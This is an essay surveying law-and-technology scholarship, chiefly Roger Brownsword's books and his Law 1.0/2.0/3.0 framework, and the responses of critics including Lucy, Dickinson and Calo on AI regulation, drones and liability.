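The textbook belongs to Cambridge's Law in Context series. It is a book of "text and materials", which alternates explanation with long extracts from judgments, legislation and other authors, so students can read the Strasbourg judges' own words and argue with them. Brownsword and Goodwin explain the regulatory environment and its challenges before they take up particular technologies. This order helps beginners, who can learn to ask why a rule about the internet fails and then ask the same about the regulation of fertility clinics.

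Sethi (2012) reviewed the book for SCRIPTed in *Law and Technologies of the Twenty-First Century* and thought it balanced the promise of new technologies well against their dangers. She praised its attention to public participation and to the unintended consequences of regulation. She also found it interesting that the book sorts regulatory environments into three generations, moving from signals about what people ought to do towards control that doesn't depend on them. Her one complaint was that the long extracts break up the chapters and might have gone in an annex. That would make the book easier to read straight through, but students tend to skip annexes, and the Marper judgment is worth reading.

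In *Law and the Technologies of the Twenty–First Century*, a review for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Murphy (2013) assessed the book from a teacher's perspective. She said she would happily use it as the core text for a specialist module, or use parts of it in a human rights or introductory law course, where accessible material on "big questions" about law is hard to find. Cambridge quotes this passage in its publicity, which leaves out any reservations she had.

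The publisher describes the authors as a leading scholar and "a scholar new to the area", though Goodwin had already edited a volume on technology regulation with Koops and Leenes in 2010. She was a senior lecturer at Tilburg, had done field research for the European Roma Rights Center in Budapest, and had helped found the *German Law Journal*. Cambridge credits both authors with the chapters, so her share can only be inferred. Her experience fits the chapter on human rights and the book's discussion of regulation beyond the nation state, but Brownsword had already written on both.

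### The Handbook

*The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (Brownsword, Scotford and Yeung, 2017) followed five years later, with an introduction and 52 chapters over 1,339 pages. The editors put each chapter online once it had passed peer review, before the printed book appeared. Eloise Scotford, the editor new to these collaborations, is an environmental lawyer who taught at King's before moving to University College London. The Handbook has far more on the environment than the 2008 collection, including chapters on carbon capture, solar climate engineering and the law of nuisance. This is probably due in part to Scotford, though the editors take joint credit for the whole book.

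Scotford, Brownsword and Yeung also wrote the introduction together, titled *Law, Regulation and Technology: the Field, Frame and Focal Questions* (2017). Brownsword may have suggested the subtitle, because he had published his own chapter, *Field, Frame and Focus* (2017), in another book that February.

Summarizing the aims of Brownsword and colleagues, the publisher describes the field as a "nascent but growing" body of scholarship on the legal, social and ethical dimensions of technological innovation. The editors connect it with the study of regulatory governance, so its subject is wider than legal rules. In their account, new technologies unsettle legal doctrines and institutions, legal regimes influence how technologies develop, and regulators use some of the new technologies as tools.

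The central questions are whether an innovation might harm human health or the environment, what its ethical implications are, and whether it erodes values such as dignity, privacy and democracy that underpin existing law. These closely resemble the textbook's questions about prudence and legitimacy. Effectiveness and connection matter more in the later chapters, which cover what regulators do.

The part on values, which follows the introduction, opens with Brownsword's "Law, Liberty, and Technology". He separates what the rules permit people to do from what they can do in practice. A driver whose car has a permanent speed limiter may be legally free to go faster on a private track, but she can't. Lawyers who look only at the rules would miss this loss of liberty, so Brownsword wants them to watch technological management as closely as they watch legislation. Brownsword and Harel (2019) later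 applied the theme to criminal justice in *Law, liberty and technology*. They are concerned about a shift from responding to crime towards preventing it, with automated processes taking over from people.

The third part has fifteen chapters, most of them on an established branch of law such as contract, torts or family law. Easterbrook might have approved, because the authors start from general law and ask what technology does to it. Arthur Cockfield, who had complained in 2007 that scholars worked in separate compartments, wrote the chapter on tax. The chapters are still divided by field, but readers can now compare them in one book.

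The editors return to targets and tools in the fourth part, which has five chapters on regulating new technologies and eight on technology as regulation. Amber Marks and Ben Bowling, now with Colman Keenan, write again about automation in criminal justice. Yeung, who had written about ticket barriers in 2008, asks whether regulators may legitimately use biomedical interventions on human beings. It is much harder to walk away from a change to one's own body than from a ticket barrier. Some chapters fit their headings less well. Robin Bradley Kar and John Lindo's chapter on race and genomics, for instance, is mainly about equal treatment under the law.

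The last part covers six areas of policy, from medicine to food, water, energy and the environment. The two chapters on medicine take opposing views. John Harris and David Lawrence write about "legislative rigidity", while Bärbel Dorbeck-Jung calls it a myth that law stifles innovation. Her example is adaptive drug licensing, in which a regulator approves a medicine for limited use and revises the terms as evidence comes in. She says this maintains "legitimate regulatory connections", a phrase that combines two of the textbook's challenges. Goodwin wrote a chapter on whether sperm can be property, and Murphy, who reviewed the textbook, wrote one on human rights.

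The Handbook covers climate, which partly addresses Kirby's complaint about the 2007 conference. It has no chapter devoted to nuclear technology or outer space, and it may cover poorer countries less than the 2008 collection, which had chapters on the "nano-divide" and on renewable energy in China. The only places named in the Handbook's chapter titles are Europe, Britain, Australia and the United States. The titles also don't mention nanotechnology, which was prominent in the 2008 collection, and finance is not among the six policy areas.

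Legal writers have since cited the Handbook as a broad overview of the field. It was a book for libraries, at £220 in hardback, while students could buy the textbook in paperback for £35. The contributors wrote about robots, data mining and autonomous weapons, but none of the 52 chapters has "artificial intelligence" in its title.

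## Growth, rivals and the dispute over coherence, 2018 to 2026

In 2021, Brownsword and Somsen wrote in an editorial for their journal that law, innovation and technology had "come of age". The publisher had given them more pages, and they hoped to print eight or nine articles an issue. They noted that in 2009 they had correctly predicted new technologies, new books and more submissions. Their 2009 predictions did not include Bitcoin, which appeared that year.

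The journal has grown, and its 2024 volume has more than 550 pages. It also has more competition. In 2019 scholars at Tilburg started *Technology and Regulation*, which published Leenes's history of the subject, and Queensland University of Technology started *Law, Technology and Humans*. Brownsword (2025) recalls in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology* that when lawyers at Leiden set up a centre for law and digital technologies in the mid-1980s, very few of their colleagues elsewhere thought such things concerned them. He now finds such research centres commonplace. The publisher of his *Law in a Technological Context* (2026) says he has publications in Chinese, French, German, Italian and Portuguese as well as English.

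Other scholars define their positions against Brownsword's, which is better evidence of his influence than the fact that people publish on the subject. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) criticise Brownsword, Hildebrandt and Lucy. Outside law, the philosopher Seth Lazar contrasts his view of legitimate power with Brownsword's, though only in a footnote to his lecture "Governing the Algorithmic City".

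A subject can have journals and critics and still be a loose collection of topics. Michael Guihot raised that problem in 2019 in "Coherence in Technology Law", an article in Brownsword and Somsen's journal. The editors cited it in 2021 to support their remark about coming of age. It is odd support, since people seldom ask whether an established field such as contract law is coherent. Brownsword had meanwhile mapped the field, and the editors used his map in their editorial.

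### A drone at Gatwick

In December 2018, London's Gatwick Airport closed because people reported drones near its perimeter. Brownsword used the closure in his short 2020 book *Law 3.0* to distinguish three ways of thinking about law.

In Law 1.0, lawyers apply general principles to particular facts. They ask how a new technology fits existing categories and whether the answer is consistent with the rest of the law. The law already banned drones from zones around airfields, so a Law 1.0 lawyer would ask whether the person flying a drone there had broken the ban.

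Law 2.0 is Brownsword's term for making rules that serve a policy. For example, Britain's airline pilots complained that the no-fly zones for drones around airports were too small and that nobody enforced them properly. The government then changed the law and gave the police new powers.

In Law 3.0, people consider technology as well as rules. One option is technological management, such as software that stops a drone from flying near an airfield. In May 2019 Britain's air traffic service said that most modern, high-end drones already had this software. It works less well against somebody who builds a drone at home. Lucy notes that some people have since doubted that there was any drone at Gatwick, and if they are right, none of the three approaches would have kept the runway open.

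Brownsword and Somsen describe Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 as coexisting "conversations". The labels therefore describe how people are thinking, and the same rule can come up in more than one conversation. An exclusion zone belongs to Law 2.0 when ministers ask whether it is wide enough, and to Law 1.0 when a court decides whether someone flew inside it. Law 1.0 takes place in the courts and Law 2.0 in governments and legislatures. Law 3.0, which the editors describe as "everywhere and yet, publicly, transparently, and officially, nowhere", has no such set place because the police, tax authorities, banks and technology companies often adopt technical measures without any public debate.

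Classifying scholarship as Law 1.0, 2.0 or 3.0 adds to the older distinction between technology as a target of regulation and technology as a tool. Work on licensing embryo research treats technology as a target and belongs to Law 2.0, while Yeung's ticket barriers use it as a tool and belong to Law 3.0. Law 1.0 covers the work of the lawyers Easterbrook wanted to train. Law 3.0 is also wider than technological management because it includes technology that helps officials apply rules, such as the video replays soccer referees consult.

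In *Roger Brownsword (2020) Law 3.0*, a review for the Queensland journal, Downey (2021) agreed with most of this but objected that the idea was not really new. Engineers in the twentieth century put concrete barriers between road lanes, which prevent head-on collisions whatever the drivers intend. Downey admitted that this might be a quibble. Brownsword calls Law 3.0 to some extent "an old story", and the editorial lists locks on doors among its examples. Brownsword's case depends on how much more regulators can now do by such means.

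### How much human involvement?

Brownsword and Somsen applied the map to AI, starting with the European Union's plans. In 2019 an expert group advising the EU had said that AI should be "trustworthy" and "human-centric". The editors replied that this might mean only that AI should serve humanity and comply with European law. The group had also named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The editors pointed out that all four are open to interpretation and may conflict.

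The European Commission went further in 2020 by proposing to concentrate on high-risk uses. An error in a hospital's appointment system would not normally justify legislation, but an error in surgery might kill the patient. For high-risk uses, the Commission wanted "appropriate involvement by human beings". Brownsword and Somsen complained that nobody can know what this requires until someone specifies how much and what kind of involvement is appropriate. The complaint is fair, because a surgeon who can stop the machine at any moment and a manager who reads a monthly report on its mistakes are both involved.

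They also thought the question would get harder as machines took over more of the regulating. People may disagree about the ground rules for AI, but they still decide them. Once machines apply rules to people, and perhaps eventually settle regulatory questions among themselves, it is less clear who is in a position to say what is appropriate.

The editorial then turns to the nine "planetary boundaries" that many scientists accept. These are numerical limits on things such as carbon dioxide and the loss of species, beyond which the earth becomes dangerous for people. The editors suggest that these limits interact in ways too complex for ordinary regulation, so AI might help to set standards and other technologies might enforce them. Environmentalists who think the law already favours people too much may even welcome a smaller role for human judgement. This part relies on Somsen's work, and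 he probably wrote it. It conflicts somewhat with the earlier worry about losing human control, and the editors do not resolve this.

By 2025 the EU had its AI Act, which Brownsword described as "a complex and calibrated set of terms and conditions" for socially acceptable AI. He expected lawyers to argue about what "human-centric" means whenever they had to interpret it. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and he thought scandals over automated government in the Netherlands and Australia might help that restriction survive for some time. But he did not expect anyone to permanently settle how work should be divided between people and machines.

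### A clean break?

Lucy calls Brownsword "our leading and most interesting jurist of technological management" but divides legal history differently. His review is partly fiction, in which legal historians in 2061 look back on our time. They see one clean break, between legalism, which is roughly Law 1.0, and a "regulatory paradigm". People who think within that paradigm will treat almost anything as a problem and accept any solution that works, much as a mechanic does with a car. To them, a wider exclusion zone and a drone that cannot enter it are two solutions to the same problem, so on this account the line between Law 2.0 and Law 3.0 matters less than Brownsword supposes.

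Lucy also doubts the line between Law 1.0 and Law 2.0. In 1751 Parliament appointed four committees to sort out tangled statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. Lawmakers had been passing acts for particular purposes without considering how they fitted together, a practice Brownsword associates with Law 2.0 and the arrival of industry. This evidence is also awkward for Lucy, because the historians he relies on say that the regulatory paradigm was fully formed only by the late 1970s. Brownsword can answer this evidence more easily, because he does not need to date the three conversations if they coexist, but he would have to weaken his claim that new technology started the second one.

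Lucy also objects that ordinary legal reasoning is more resilient than Brownsword allows. It applies the same rules to everyone, unlike feudal law, which gave knights, clergy and serfs different rights. In Lucy's story, people rediscover the value of common rules after governments overwhelm them with statutes and then use AI to give each person individual instructions, a system protesters call "Feudalism 2.0".

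Judges can also develop old doctrines to answer new questions. Lucy imagines courts that compare driverless cars with animals, whose keepers may be liable for the harm they do, and gradually build a general rule of liability without fault. Courts in other countries wait two decades for legislators to act, then adopt the same rule themselves. None of this has happened, so it shows only what courts might do. Brownsword and Somsen's own editorial gives better evidence for Lucy's view. They report that courts had recently granted legal personality to nature and ordered states to do more to protect the global environment. They admit, with some surprise, that constructive change was coming more from courts than from regulators.

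### Leaving technology to the general law

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, has much more confidence in courts. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he says he thinks contract, property, tort and criminal law can deal with most new technologies. Easterbrook, whom he cites, said much the same thirty years earlier.

Dickinson's best example is defamation by chatbots. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote the statement, but Dickinson follows the legal scholar Eugene Volokh in arguing that this makes no difference. Liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, and the fault can lie in a machine's design. In a 1983 case from Georgia, a telephone company faced liability for libel after its directory printed a car repair shop's slogan,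 "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On the same reasoning, an AI company could be liable for a defective design, or for leaving a falsehood in place after learning of it.

He argues that statutes written for one technology tend to age badly and to suit the largest companies, which help to write them. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, an interview with a law professor at the University of Washington, includes a more recent example. Calo says Nevada passed a law on driverless cars with Google's car in mind. Luxury carmakers then found that it seemed to cover lane correction and self-parking as well, and within a year the state had to repeal it and start again.

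Dickinson finds accidents harder. A driverless truck might accelerate into a traffic jam because its software has misclassified the stopped cars as scenery, and nobody may be able to identify a human error. He says courts could leave the injured without compensation or make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. Both answers have precedents, but choosing between them means deciding who should bear the losses a new technology causes. Brownsword thinks judges typically have neither the mandate nor the resources for such decisions.

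Dickinson also wants new technologies to be lawful until they cause harm. That is reasonable when a chatbot states a falsehood, which a company can correct, but waiting for harm is hard to justify when a drone could hit an airliner. His proposal deals less well with technology that is itself used to regulate people. A driver whose car is built not to exceed a set speed has lost some freedom, but she probably has no injury to sue over.

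### A method for the field

Other American scholars wanted more structure. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2020) complained that lawyers study drones separately under privacy law, property law and the law of armed conflict, and so keep reinventing "the regulatory wheel". Cockfield and Pridmore had made nearly the same complaint in 2007, and the Handbook evidently had not solved the problem, at least in the United States.

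Calo thinks that work in the field often lacks rigour and coherence, and he offered a remedy in his book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025). A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website says that the field "has yet to cohere". Calo told Hendrix that technology now touches almost every area of law, so the subject matter no longer sets these scholars apart. He wants a common method to do so.

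The method has four steps, which he illustrated with augmented reality, meaning technology that adds digital images to what people see:

1. Define the technology. *Pokémon Go*, a fighter pilot's display and the ghosts in a haunted house attraction are all augmented reality, so the scholar has to say which is under discussion and what is new about it.
2. Work out how it changes what people can do, and who gains or suffers. Here Calo borrows from design, psychology and the social study of technology.
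3. Analyse the law and state the standard of judgement. A scholar may want to restore the position before the technology arrived, promote a goal such as efficiency, or argue for something new.
4. Compare the possible interventions and justify a choice.

The book applies this to tort law, which is usually concerned with physical harm. Someone who alters what another person sees could injure them without touching them, and Calo proposes that courts recognise this as a wrong.

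Reviewers mostly welcomed the method. Daniel Gervais, writing for Jotwell, thought it gave an "unruly field" a shared structure, though he wanted more about power and inequality. Lavrenteva (2025), in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, said the field had long lacked such a method but found that this one relied heavily on a single concept, "affordances", or what a thing enables people to do. In SCRIPTed, Wu (2026) suggested also working in reverse, for example by collecting the laws that mention autonomous vehicles and asking how well each law defines them. Yarmak's *Ryan Calo (2025) Law and Technology* followed in *Law, Technology and Humans* in November 2026.

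Calo's steps should make disagreements easier to locate, because scholars would have to declare what they are trying to achieve. They are less convincing as a boundary for the field. Calo says that they resemble what most scholars of law and technology already do, and that a Senate staffer could use them just as well. Nor do they supply the unifying principles that Easterbrook found missing, since two people can follow all four steps without agreeing on anything.

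### Five conversations

Brownsword took another route in his 2025 article, which began as a lecture at Leiden in June 2024. He proposed placing both law and technology within the study of governance, and set out five conversations that lawyers might have:

1. How should lawyers frame their interest in technology?
2. Why does law govern imperfectly, and why are people discontented with it?
3. How far should tools replace rules, and machines replace people?
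4. Why should anyone respect the law, and what is good governance?
5. What are the prospects for law, and for governance of any kind?

Brownsword counts religion, markets, ethics and computer code as forms of governance alongside law. This lets lawyers compare how rules and designs work without worrying about whether code is really "law", and gives them something to discuss with other disciplines. His more urgent reason is that new technologies may give enormous power to people who don't care whether civilisation survives. The philosopher Toby Ord has listed the disciplines needed to understand and reduce such dangers, from physics to international relations, and Brownsword writes that it "cannot be right" that the list leaves out law.

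Brownsword bases his standard for good governance on conditions that every human community depends on: a habitable planet, peaceful coexistence, and circumstances in which people can choose their own purposes. He calls these conditions foundational to distinguish them from the fundamental values that a particular community happens to recognise.

He tests the distinction on an April 2024 case in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached the right to private life by doing too little about climate change. A dissenting judge accused the majority of inventing a right. Brownsword would have preferred the Court to say that the right to private life presupposes a habitable planet, and he thinks any court should hear such claims until better institutions exist. He makes a similar criticism of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which protects human rights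 but does not separately name the conditions that make them possible. His proposal for the courts would give judges a great deal of power over climate policy, which is in tension with his doubts about their mandate to manage technological change.

The article largely answers Lazar, who had read Brownsword as treating government by law as the basic case. Brownsword replied that he had only assumed this for the sake of argument in an earlier book, and that his position was now very close to Lazar's. The article also partly answers Lucy's worry about regulators who accept anything that works, because Brownsword says those who govern should not put efficiency ahead of legitimacy. He does not explain why legislatures would write better technology laws than Dickinson expects, and he offers no procedure comparable to Calo's.

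Brownsword cites Guihot and suggests that coherence "might now be easy to find", because every essay in the field would start from the human need for governance. But many essays outside the field would start there too. Brownsword accepts this, and says that all legal thinking should start from governance, whether or not technology is involved. Easterbrook could reply that students should then take a course on governance instead of one on technology.

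*Law in a Technological Context* looks back over earlier work in nine chapters, all by Brownsword, at least six of which first appeared in *Law, Innovation and Technology* between 2009 and 2022. One part is about regulators managing the change from one technology to another, and the next is about regulators using technology themselves. They give new names to the 2008 distinction between technology as a target of regulation and as a tool for it.
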